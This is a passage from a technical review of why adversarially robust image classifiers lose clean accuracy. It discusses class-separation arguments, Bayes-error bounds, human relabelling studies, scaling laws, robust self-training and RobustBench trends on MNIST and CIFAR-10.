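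Samples from the distribution of strong and weak features would also count as separated. With 900 weak features and 60,000 samples, the closest two inputs with different labels would typically be about 3.2 apart, and an epsilon of 0.2 requires a distance of only 0.4. Relative to epsilon, these samples are better separated than CIFAR-10, but Theorem 2.1 proves that the distribution has a trade-off. Yang and colleagues reject it as a model of photographs because its classes overlap and those in image datasets don't. Their measurements can't establish that difference, because samples from the overlapping distribution would look separated too.

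They also cite two papers that used optimal transport, which pairs nearby inputs from different classes, much like the argument for the ten intervals. These papers found no lower limit above zero on robust error for standard datasets at the usual perturbation sizes. The calculation can miss the same overlap if it pairs only images in the dataset.

### Low-dimensional data

Distances between samples would be more informative if photographs varied in far fewer than 3,072 ways. Many researchers think they do, and that real images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. An attack that pushes an image off this surface moves it where no natural images occur, so a classifier can keep the original label there without losing clean accuracy.

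*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. It also finds adversarial examples on the manifold, sometimes using a generative model to approximate it. Networks that are more robust to these on-manifold examples are also more accurate on new images, and training on the examples improves that accuracy. For ordinary adversarial examples, the paper claims only that robustness and accuracy don't necessarily conflict. When a network with the same architecture becomes more accurate, for example because it has more training data, it doesn't become less robust.

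Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study two kinds of two-class data, Gaussian mixtures and generalized linear models. They show theoretically that some models are nearly optimal for both clean and robust accuracy when the features lie on a low-dimensional manifold. They support the theory with numerical experiments, including one on a generative model fitted to MNIST.

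The strong and weak features help explain why dimension matters. The 900 weak features are useful only because their noise is independent and averages out. If all 900 were copies of one feature, their values would lie on a line, and together they would predict the correct class only 54% of the time. The Bayes-optimal classifier would then rely almost entirely on the strong feature, with about 95% clean and robust accuracy, and the trade-off would almost disappear.

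Even when the data has low dimension, the classes must be far enough apart along the manifold, compared with how far the attacker can move an image. For example, the ten alternating intervals lie on a line, but an attacker who can move an input by a full interval defeats the Bayes-optimal classifier every time. Measuring the distance between image classes from a finite set of photographs requires an assumption about the images in between.

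### Estimates of class overlap

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, by Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, makes such an assumption and reaches a much less favourable result. It puts the maximum robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 67.49%, at an epsilon of only 2/255. Certified accuracy, the share of images on which a program can prove that no attack succeeds, had reached 62.84% by 2023.

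Robust training assigns each image's label to every point in B(x), so Zhang and Sun treat it as fitting a new distribution in which each label spreads evenly over its surroundings. They prove that this spreading never reduces the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. The error usually rises if labels from different classes spread into the same region.

The true distribution is known for a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons. Spreading its labels by 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The paper's formula for the upper limit on robust accuracy, which also excludes points near the new boundary, gives 85.72%. Certified training reached 84.24%.

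For CIFAR-10, they have to estimate the distribution, using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on every sampled image and adds up the bumps for each class. Classes overlap where their bumps do, so wider bumps increase the overlap and reduce the upper limit on accuracy. The closest training images from different classes are about 54 levels apart, so spreading their labels by two levels wouldn't bring any of them together. The overlap must therefore come almost entirely from the bumps, and the main text doesn't report how the 67.49% figure changes with their width.

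The comparison with ordinary Bayes error is also uncertain. Zhang and Sun report a Bayes error of 3.1% to 5.2% for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and an unavoidable robust error at least six times as large. But they obtained the two errors by different methods, which may explain part of the difference.

A more basic problem is that the formula can give a positive unavoidable error when the true value is zero. Suppose the only possible inputs are 0 and 2.5, with different labels, and an attacker can move either by up to 1. A boundary at 1.25 gives perfect robust accuracy. The formula spreads each label by 1, which gives the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5. It then spreads these by 1 again, and the results overlap between 0.5 and 2. A quarter of each interval from the first spread lies in that overlap, so the formula gives an unavoidable error of 25%.

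Results from trained networks also cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 figure. The limit is meant to apply to every classifier, and a larger epsilon can only lower it. Yet the top RobustBench model keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the limit could still hold, but only if AutoAttack missed successful attacks on more than 6% of the test images.

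Zhang and Sun have a good reply to the claim that image classes are completely separate. They point to CIFAR-10H, in which human annotators relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed about more than a third of them. The perfect classifier in Yang and colleagues' theorem requires every image's label to be certain, but the margin condition requires only that the most probable label stay the same.

### Digits that people relabel

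Researchers can also show people altered images and ask what they see, without estimating a distribution. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did this with MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They looked for small changes that alter the digit a person sees but not the model's answer. They call the resulting images invariance adversarial examples, because the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

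Their program takes a digit, searches the dataset for images of other digits, and rotates or shifts them slightly to match the original as closely as possible. It then changes the original to be more like the best match, within the allowed perturbation. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. An altered digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

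| Allowed change | Made by | Share of digits relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, by any amount | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

In the first row, the successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published model that is proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set when every pixel can change by up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on digits that most people would now call something else.

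Adversarially trained models showed the same weakness. On digits that people labelled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against changes of that size never did. The larger the changes used in training, the less often the model matched people's labels. Even models trained against changes smaller than 0.1 matched them less often than the undefended network. Rotating and shifting the training digits helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

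These results seem to conflict with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. At an epsilon of 0.3, classes need to be 0.6 apart for a classifier to be both robust and accurate, and the closest training digits from different classes are 0.737 apart. Yet people relabelled about a quarter of the handmade digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Even an infinite dataset prepared this way might not contain the handmade digits, so a classifier can mislabel them without losing clean accuracy.

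They suggest that some patterns are too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an eight and can still do so after a perturbation of 0.4, but it would be a poor guide to eights in general. A model that relies on such patterns can score well on both clean and robust accuracy while ignoring changes that matter to people.

The margin condition has two versions. The first considers only natural inputs and can hold on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, in which case robustness needn't reduce clean accuracy. The second also considers how a person would label any altered image, and it fails for many digits. Standard robust accuracy then counts some wrong answers as correct, even if clean accuracy doesn't suffer.

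In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird recognisable. Choosing another distance wouldn't easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always ranks images as people do is as hard as classifying them perfectly, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would make no mistakes.

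### A predicted ceiling for CIFAR-10

The altered digits required perturbations of 0.3 or 0.4, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the 8/255 bound in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the model that led RobustBench in April 2026 and asked how much more the same approach could improve robustness.

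They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, with 6 to 316 million weights, using TRADES on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights N and the number of images D. For images as good as real ones, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term, 0.48, would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data. For 316 million weights and 100 million images, the first term is about 0.06 and the second about 0.14, so the last term makes up most of the loss.

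Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90%, which they take as the upper limit. Reaching human performance would require roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

The ceiling is less certain than the formula suggests. A second formula, fitted to more of the data, leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to a ceiling of about 87%. Both estimates are long extrapolations from models with at most about 74% robust accuracy. They also come from one family of networks trained with one objective, TRADES, so part of the remaining loss could be due to the objective or the architecture, and a different method might lower it.

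To see whether the images set the limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions and later the originals, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 also classified the altered images. On average, accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals.

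If the three people and GPT-4 would have correctly classified all 7,371 images that the model got right, the people's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The human figure is very close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues see this as support for both figures.

An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. In one example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog. The rest no longer clearly showed anything. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy 96.46%.

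The study is small, and its judges were members of the research team. They saw only the images that were hardest for the model, and they also misclassified some of the originals, so the attack didn't cause every invalid image. But 7.3% isn't a reliable upper limit either, because AutoAttack is designed to fool the model, and an attack designed to change what people see might succeed on more images.

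Human mistakes also don't set a firm limit on network accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that a network can get an invalid image right only by chance. But the certified MNIST model kept the original label for most of the altered digits, including many that people had relabelled. A network could do the same on CIFAR-10 if the altered horse isn't too close to any real dog photograph. The two 90% figures may therefore agree partly by coincidence.

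Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that adversarial images fool people more easily if they were made to attack a robust network. This complicates the manifold argument, because attacks on such networks sometimes produce what looks like a natural image of another class instead of an image with meaningless noise.

### Where the margin condition is plausible

The distances between samples carry little weight, so a judgment about the margin condition has to rest mostly on what people see.

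| Dataset and epsilon | Does the most probable label stay the same within B(x)? |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Probably, for nearly all digits |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Perhaps for natural digits; people relabel about a quarter of the handmade changes |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Often not, since people relabel up to 88% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Perhaps, but the only evidence is the distance between samples |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Probably, for nearly all photographs |
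| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | For most photographs, with exceptions of at least a few percent |
| CIFAR-10, 25/255 or more | Often not |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | Probably, apart from a few mislabelled duplicates |

The entries for 2/255 and Restricted ImageNet are inferences from how small the changes are, about two colour levels for the first and one for the second. The entry for 25/255 relies on the user study by Sharif and colleagues. Gourdeau's doubts about MNIST apply to attackers who can completely repaint a few pixels, but an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.1 can't draw a stroke.

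The exceptions at 8/255 could matter. Chowdhury and Urner's result implies that if 7.3% of photographs lie within epsilon of the Bayes-optimal boundary, using the standard robust error can lower clean accuracy by at most 7.3 points. Bunzel measured an average gap of 7.59 points, so the definition could in principle explain much of it. But 7.3 points is only an upper limit, and the actual loss on the ten intervals was zero. At 2/255, where such exceptions should be much rarer, Tsipras and colleagues' network still lost about 2.6 points of clean accuracy, and the definition is a less likely explanation for that loss.

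Pang and colleagues' argument requires the label probabilities to change within B(x), but the most probable class can stay the same. People were less accurate on the altered CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that these probabilities do change at 8/255, at least for the quarter of test images on which the best model fails. The study is too small to show how much they change, because only three people and one other model judged each image.

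## Limited data and limited models as causes of the cost

In some settings, such as perturbations of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the definition of robust error probably doesn't cause the loss of clean accuracy. The 50,000 training images may be too few to learn a classifier that is both robust and accurate, or the network may be unable to represent one.

### Correct extra data can make a fit worse

The staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues isolates the effect of limited data. Most inputs are whole numbers, and their correct values lie on a straight line. The few other inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and share its value. The attacker can move an input only within its own step, where the correct value is constant, so the definition of robust error doesn't reduce accuracy here. The learner can represent the staircase, and its training problem is convex, so training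 can't get stuck at a poor solution.

With 40 training examples, nearly all of them at whole-number inputs, standard training fits a straight line that is also correct at whole numbers missing from the training set. Adversarial training also requires the curve to be flat around each training input, and the resulting curve predicts poorly elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, every whole number appears in the training set, and adversarial training has lower error than standard training because it also predicts correctly at the rare inputs between whole numbers.

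Suppose a learner fits the curve that bends least (a natural cubic spline) to two training points, with value 2 at x = 2 and value 3 at x = 3. The curve is a straight line, and it correctly predicts 10 at x = 10. If we add copies of each point 0.1 to either side, all with correct values, the curve has to level off near x = 2, climb, and level off again near x = 3. It stays almost flat beyond the last point, so it predicts about 3.2 at x = 10. The added values are correct, but they describe only the local shape of the function, and the learner extends that shape to places where it has no data.

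*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) works this out for linear regression without noise. The model has more weights than examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the learner uses the set with the smallest Euclidean norm.

Suppose the correct weights for three features are (2, 0, 2) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with value 2. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit will choose (0, 0, 2). Now add the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 2. The first two weights must now add up to 2, and they are smallest when each is 1, so the learner switches to (1, 1, 2). This moves the first weight closer to its correct value of 2, but moves the second away from 0, which was already correct.

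Whether this helps depends on the inputs. If the features are uncorrelated and their mean squares are 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the clean error rises from 4 to 11. If both mean squares are 1, it falls from 4 to 2. The general formula is

$$L_{\mathrm{before}} - L_{\mathrm{after}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\, w^\top \Sigma v.$$

Here Σ holds the mean squares and mean products of the features, v is the part of the correct weights that the extra data reveals, and w is the part that still has to be learned. In the example, v is (1, 1, 0) and w is (1, −1, 0). The first term is a benefit of 11, and the second is a cost of 18.

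The cost disappears once the data cover every direction. Raghunathan and colleagues also show that error can rise a lot only if the correct function is more complex than the standard fit. If the steps of the staircase have no height, the correct function is flat, and adversarial training lowers the error by making the learner less sensitive to noise.

### Labelling more images with an ordinary model

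Robust self-training uses unlabelled data to reduce the accuracy lost in making a model robust. It first trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples and uses that model to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then adversarially trains a second model on both sets.

In the three-feature example, suppose the attacker can add (1, 1, −1) to any input, which never changes the correct value. A robust model's first two weights must then add up to the third. Robust self-training picks the robust weights whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary fit, (0, 0, 2). The second feature is usually larger than the first, so changing its weight would alter those predictions more. Robust self-training therefore changes mainly the first weight, giving about (1.82, 0.18, 2). Its clean error is 0.36, compared with 4 for the ordinary fit and 11 for the smallest-norm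 fit to the perturbed data.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in this linear setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary fit and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes noiseless labels, unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that leave the correct value unchanged.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the Tiny Images collection. All the networks below are WRN-28-10s, tested against a 20-step gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

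| Training | Unlabelled photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, plain | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With plain adversarial training, the extra photographs added 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 12.7 points of robust accuracy. They also made the ordinary network more accurate, so the fair comparison is between two networks that both used them. The gap in clean accuracy between those two is 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra photographs, so more data removed about two fifths of the gap.

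The borrowed labels seem to matter, because a related method that used the same photographs only to penalize changes in the output reached 83.2% clean accuracy, slightly below what TRADES reached with no extra photographs. The robust figures are probably too high, because AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used to measure them. Croce and colleagues list a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with the TRADES version at 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

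### How many examples robustness needs

The staircase shows how a shortage of data can lower clean accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies robust accuracy instead, using two equally common classes that are normally distributed around a point θ and its opposite −θ. The data has d features. Each coordinate of θ has a typical size of 1, while the noise in each feature has a standard deviation on the order of d^(1/4), so a single feature reveals very little about the class.

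One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner simply uses the example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. For 99% robust accuracy against an attacker who can change each feature by ε, the number of examples needed grows like

$$n \sim \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this is nearly the best possible. With about a factor of log d fewer examples, no learning algorithm can do appreciably better than guessing under attack.

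Weights taken from one example are mostly noise. On an ordinary input, the noisy parts largely cancel out, while the small correct parts add up over thousands of features. An attacker can push every feature against its weight, so the noisy parts no longer cancel. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

The number of training examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the number of features, d. If ε is 0.25 and the noise is 0.6 times d^(1/4), one example gives about 99.7% clean accuracy for any large d. For 99% robust accuracy, the averaging classifier needs about 5 examples with 10,000 features, 23 with a million and 172 with 100 million. With enough examples, clean and robust accuracy both approach 100%, so there is no trade-off in the limit.

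This theorem explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the loss of clean accuracy, because clean accuracy never falls in its model. Some other mechanism, such as the staircase, has to link low robust accuracy to that loss. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off at a smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

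In the second data model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds every feature back to +1 or −1 needs only one example, so using a slightly richer classifier can remove the need for more data.

### When only a complex classifier is robust

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) uses almost the same distribution to argue that limited models can cause the trade-off. Each feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum matches the label 99.997% of the time. The sum is typically about 800 from zero, but an attacker who can move each feature by 0.5 can shift it by 20,000. Every linear classifier has substantial robust error here, but rounding each feature to 1 or −1 before summing undoes the attack completely.

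Accuracy and robustness therefore trade off among linear classifiers on this distribution, but not among classifiers in general. A linear classifier that uses a single feature is right 51% of the time with or without the attack, while one that adds up 101 features has 58% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. Someone who tried only linear classifiers could easily conclude that the data made the trade-off unavoidable.

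Rounding adds very little to a classifier, so Nakkiran gives another example in which a robust classifier needs far more computation than an ordinary one. The input contains a string of random bits and one extra number. The label is a complicated function of the bits, and the extra number also reveals it, but only through a difference small enough for the attacker to erase. An ordinary classifier can read the extra number and never make a mistake, but a robust one has to compute the function, which can take exponentially longer. Nakkiran admits that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, but a natural function could still be too hard for the networks people currently use.

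*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* presents its bound on how far the robust boundary moves as the complement of this argument. The bound holds for unrestricted classifiers.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited models explain the results on photographs. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, with and without an attack, so they seem flexible enough. This is a good argument against the crudest version of the explanation, that the networks can't fit the training images. But a network that correctly classifies 50,000 photographs and their perturbed versions may still be too limited to do the same for all other photographs at once.

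Training may also fail to find a robust network even when one exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this on synthetic data. Some features separate the classes into five alternating bands, and other, more complex features separate them into seven. Under weak attacks, adversarially trained networks were robust but used only the simpler features. Under stronger attacks, a fully robust classifier had to use both kinds, and adversarial training reached only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

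Evidence from larger image models is less clear. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that more complex models tended to resist gradient-based attacks better, but that simpler settings could be more robust against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's scores. A model can resist gradient-based attacks because its gradients are unhelpful to the attacker, so the first finding alone is weak support for Nakkiran.

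### Hard training examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) connect the trade-off to particular training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then adversarially trained networks without the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images and measured robust accuracy with an automated attack called A³.

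| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hard images raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues think adversarial training can fit such images only by memorizing them. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy. Adversarial training on the same images gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy on 10,000 easy images.

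Their theory adapts the distribution of strong and weak features. Normal examples have one robust feature and many non-robust ones. Instead of a robust feature, hard examples have a "memorization feature", which withstands attacks on the training examples but not on new ones. Under these assumptions, adding hard examples to adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on every kind of input. Clean accuracy falls on normal inputs but rises on hard ones, and it rises overall if normal examples are common enough.

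The argument depends mostly on its assumptions. Lee and colleagues support them by showing that a network classifies the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack if it trained on them, and gets none right if it didn't. But they chose these images because they are difficult for networks, so the second result is expected. Real photographs also don't divide neatly into two groups. Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy only until about 20% of the training set had been removed. At a perturbation size of 2/255, removing the hardest 10% lowered it slightly, from 83.04% to 82.70%.

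The result could support either side of the wider debate. If a photograph contains no robust feature, the cost comes from the distribution, and more data won't help. If the photograph is hard only because the training set has few others like it, more data would make it a normal example.

Lee and colleagues' proposed remedy suggests that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy isn't fixed. They keep the hard images but soften their labels, giving the correct class a probability below 1. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 54.03%, and clean accuracy hardly changed, at 87.13%.

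### Five years of larger networks and more data

If limited data or limited models cause the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as datasets and models grow. RobustBench provides a rough test. The table tracks the most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 listed by Croce and colleagues, alongside the best non-robust accuracy Bunzel gives for the same date. The numbers of weights are worked out from the architectures.

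| Year | Network | Weights | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best non-robust model | Gap in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% | 99.37% | 9.68 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% | 99.50% | 8.40 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% | 99.50% | 7.27 |
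| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | Generated | 93.25% | 70.69% | 99.50% | 6.25 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | 5.82 |

No model on the list from 2022 beat the 2021 entry. Later in 2023, a modified WRN-70-16 did slightly better than that year's entry, with 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy. The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still in first place in April 2026. Bunzel instead ranks a version of the same network as the most robust, with a processing step called MeanSparse added after training, and gives its robust accuracy as 75.28%. On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%. They report the lowest robust accuracy that any reliable attack has achieved, so a stronger attack than AutoAttack may explain the difference.

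The gap in clean accuracy shrank by almost four points while robust accuracy rose by 14 points, which is hard to explain if the definition or the distribution alone determines the trade-off. The non-robust models already had close to 100% clean accuracy, so they had little room to widen the gap.

Training recipes also changed over these years, but some entries come from the same group and differ mainly in one respect. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with and without extra real images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Moving from a WRN-28-10 to the larger WRN-70-16, with extra images in both cases, added only 1.62 points of clean accuracy and 3.11 points of robust accuracy.

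Their 2021 networks, which used 100 million generated images, show the effect of size over a wider range:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |

Larger networks were much more robust but only slightly more accurate on clean images. In these comparisons, adding data improved clean accuracy more than enlarging the network did.

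The kind of data also matters. In 2021, the best model trained with real images and the best trained with generated images had almost the same robust accuracy (66.56% and 66.10%), but the model trained with real images had 3.49 points more clean accuracy. By 2023, better image generators had closed that gap, and a WRN-70-16 trained on their output reached 93.25% clean accuracy.

Two other entries combine an ordinary network with a robust one. The more robust of the two, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Compared with the 2023 entry, its robust accuracy is about one point lower and its clean accuracy almost two points higher, and it needed no new adversarial training. A single adversarially trained network evidently doesn't always reach the best available balance between clean and robust accuracy.

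The gap is much further from closing on ImageNet. Bunzel finds that robust models at 4/255 have improved over the years, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35% clean accuracy. The best non-robust model has stood at 91.0% since 2022, more than 13 points higher. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. The 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.52 points less accurate than standard versions of the same networks.

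### What the trend implies about unlimited data

The CIFAR-10 results show that the accuracy losses of 2019 and 2020 were larger than they had to be. The gap has fallen from 8.4 points to 7.3, 6.3 and then 5.8, but these results don't show whether it will reach zero or level off at four or five. The ceiling of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict doesn't settle this either, because it is for robust accuracy.

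The comparison with the best non-robust models is also confounded, because some of them were pretrained on enormous image collections and many have other architectures. Matching the architecture can leave the robust model with more data instead. Bunzel's standard baseline for a WRN-70-16, 95.34%, is only about two points above the 2023 robust model, but it was trained without that model's generated images. A controlled test would train standard and robust versions of one network on the same dataset and repeat this as the dataset grows.

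Generated images are also an imperfect substitute for unlimited data. The generators learn from the same small set of photographs, so they can vary what those photographs contain but may rarely produce, for example, an unusual frog that the set lacks. If rare images account for much of the remaining loss, as the results on hard examples might suggest, another 300 million generated images may do little to reduce it.

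### Settings in which more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that additional data can increase the difference in clean error between robust and standard models. They study normally distributed and two-valued features under maximum-norm attacks, and identify when more data starts to reduce the gap. Their linear regression experiments show the same pattern.

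The distribution of strong and weak features shows how this can happen. With few examples, a standard learner can't determine whether most of the weak features correlate positively or negatively with the label, so it gains little from them. With more data, it learns to combine them and approaches 99.95% accuracy. A robust learner at ε = 0.2 ignores the weak features and stays at 95%, so in this case the gap grows with more data and never closes.

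*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can help, hurt, or do one and then the other. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, the effect depends on how strong the attacker is. A trade-off remains even with unlimited data if the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer. With smaller perturbations, the gap first widens and then closes as data increases.

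Two groups reached different conclusions about which stage applies to subsets of CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy with small training sets and lowered it with large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss shrank steadily as they added images, and they expect it to disappear with enough of them. The groups also disagree on MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy at any training-set size, a result they attribute to better initial weights. If initial weights can determine whether clean accuracy falls at all, curves from a single training recipe are a poor guide to what would happen with unlimited data.
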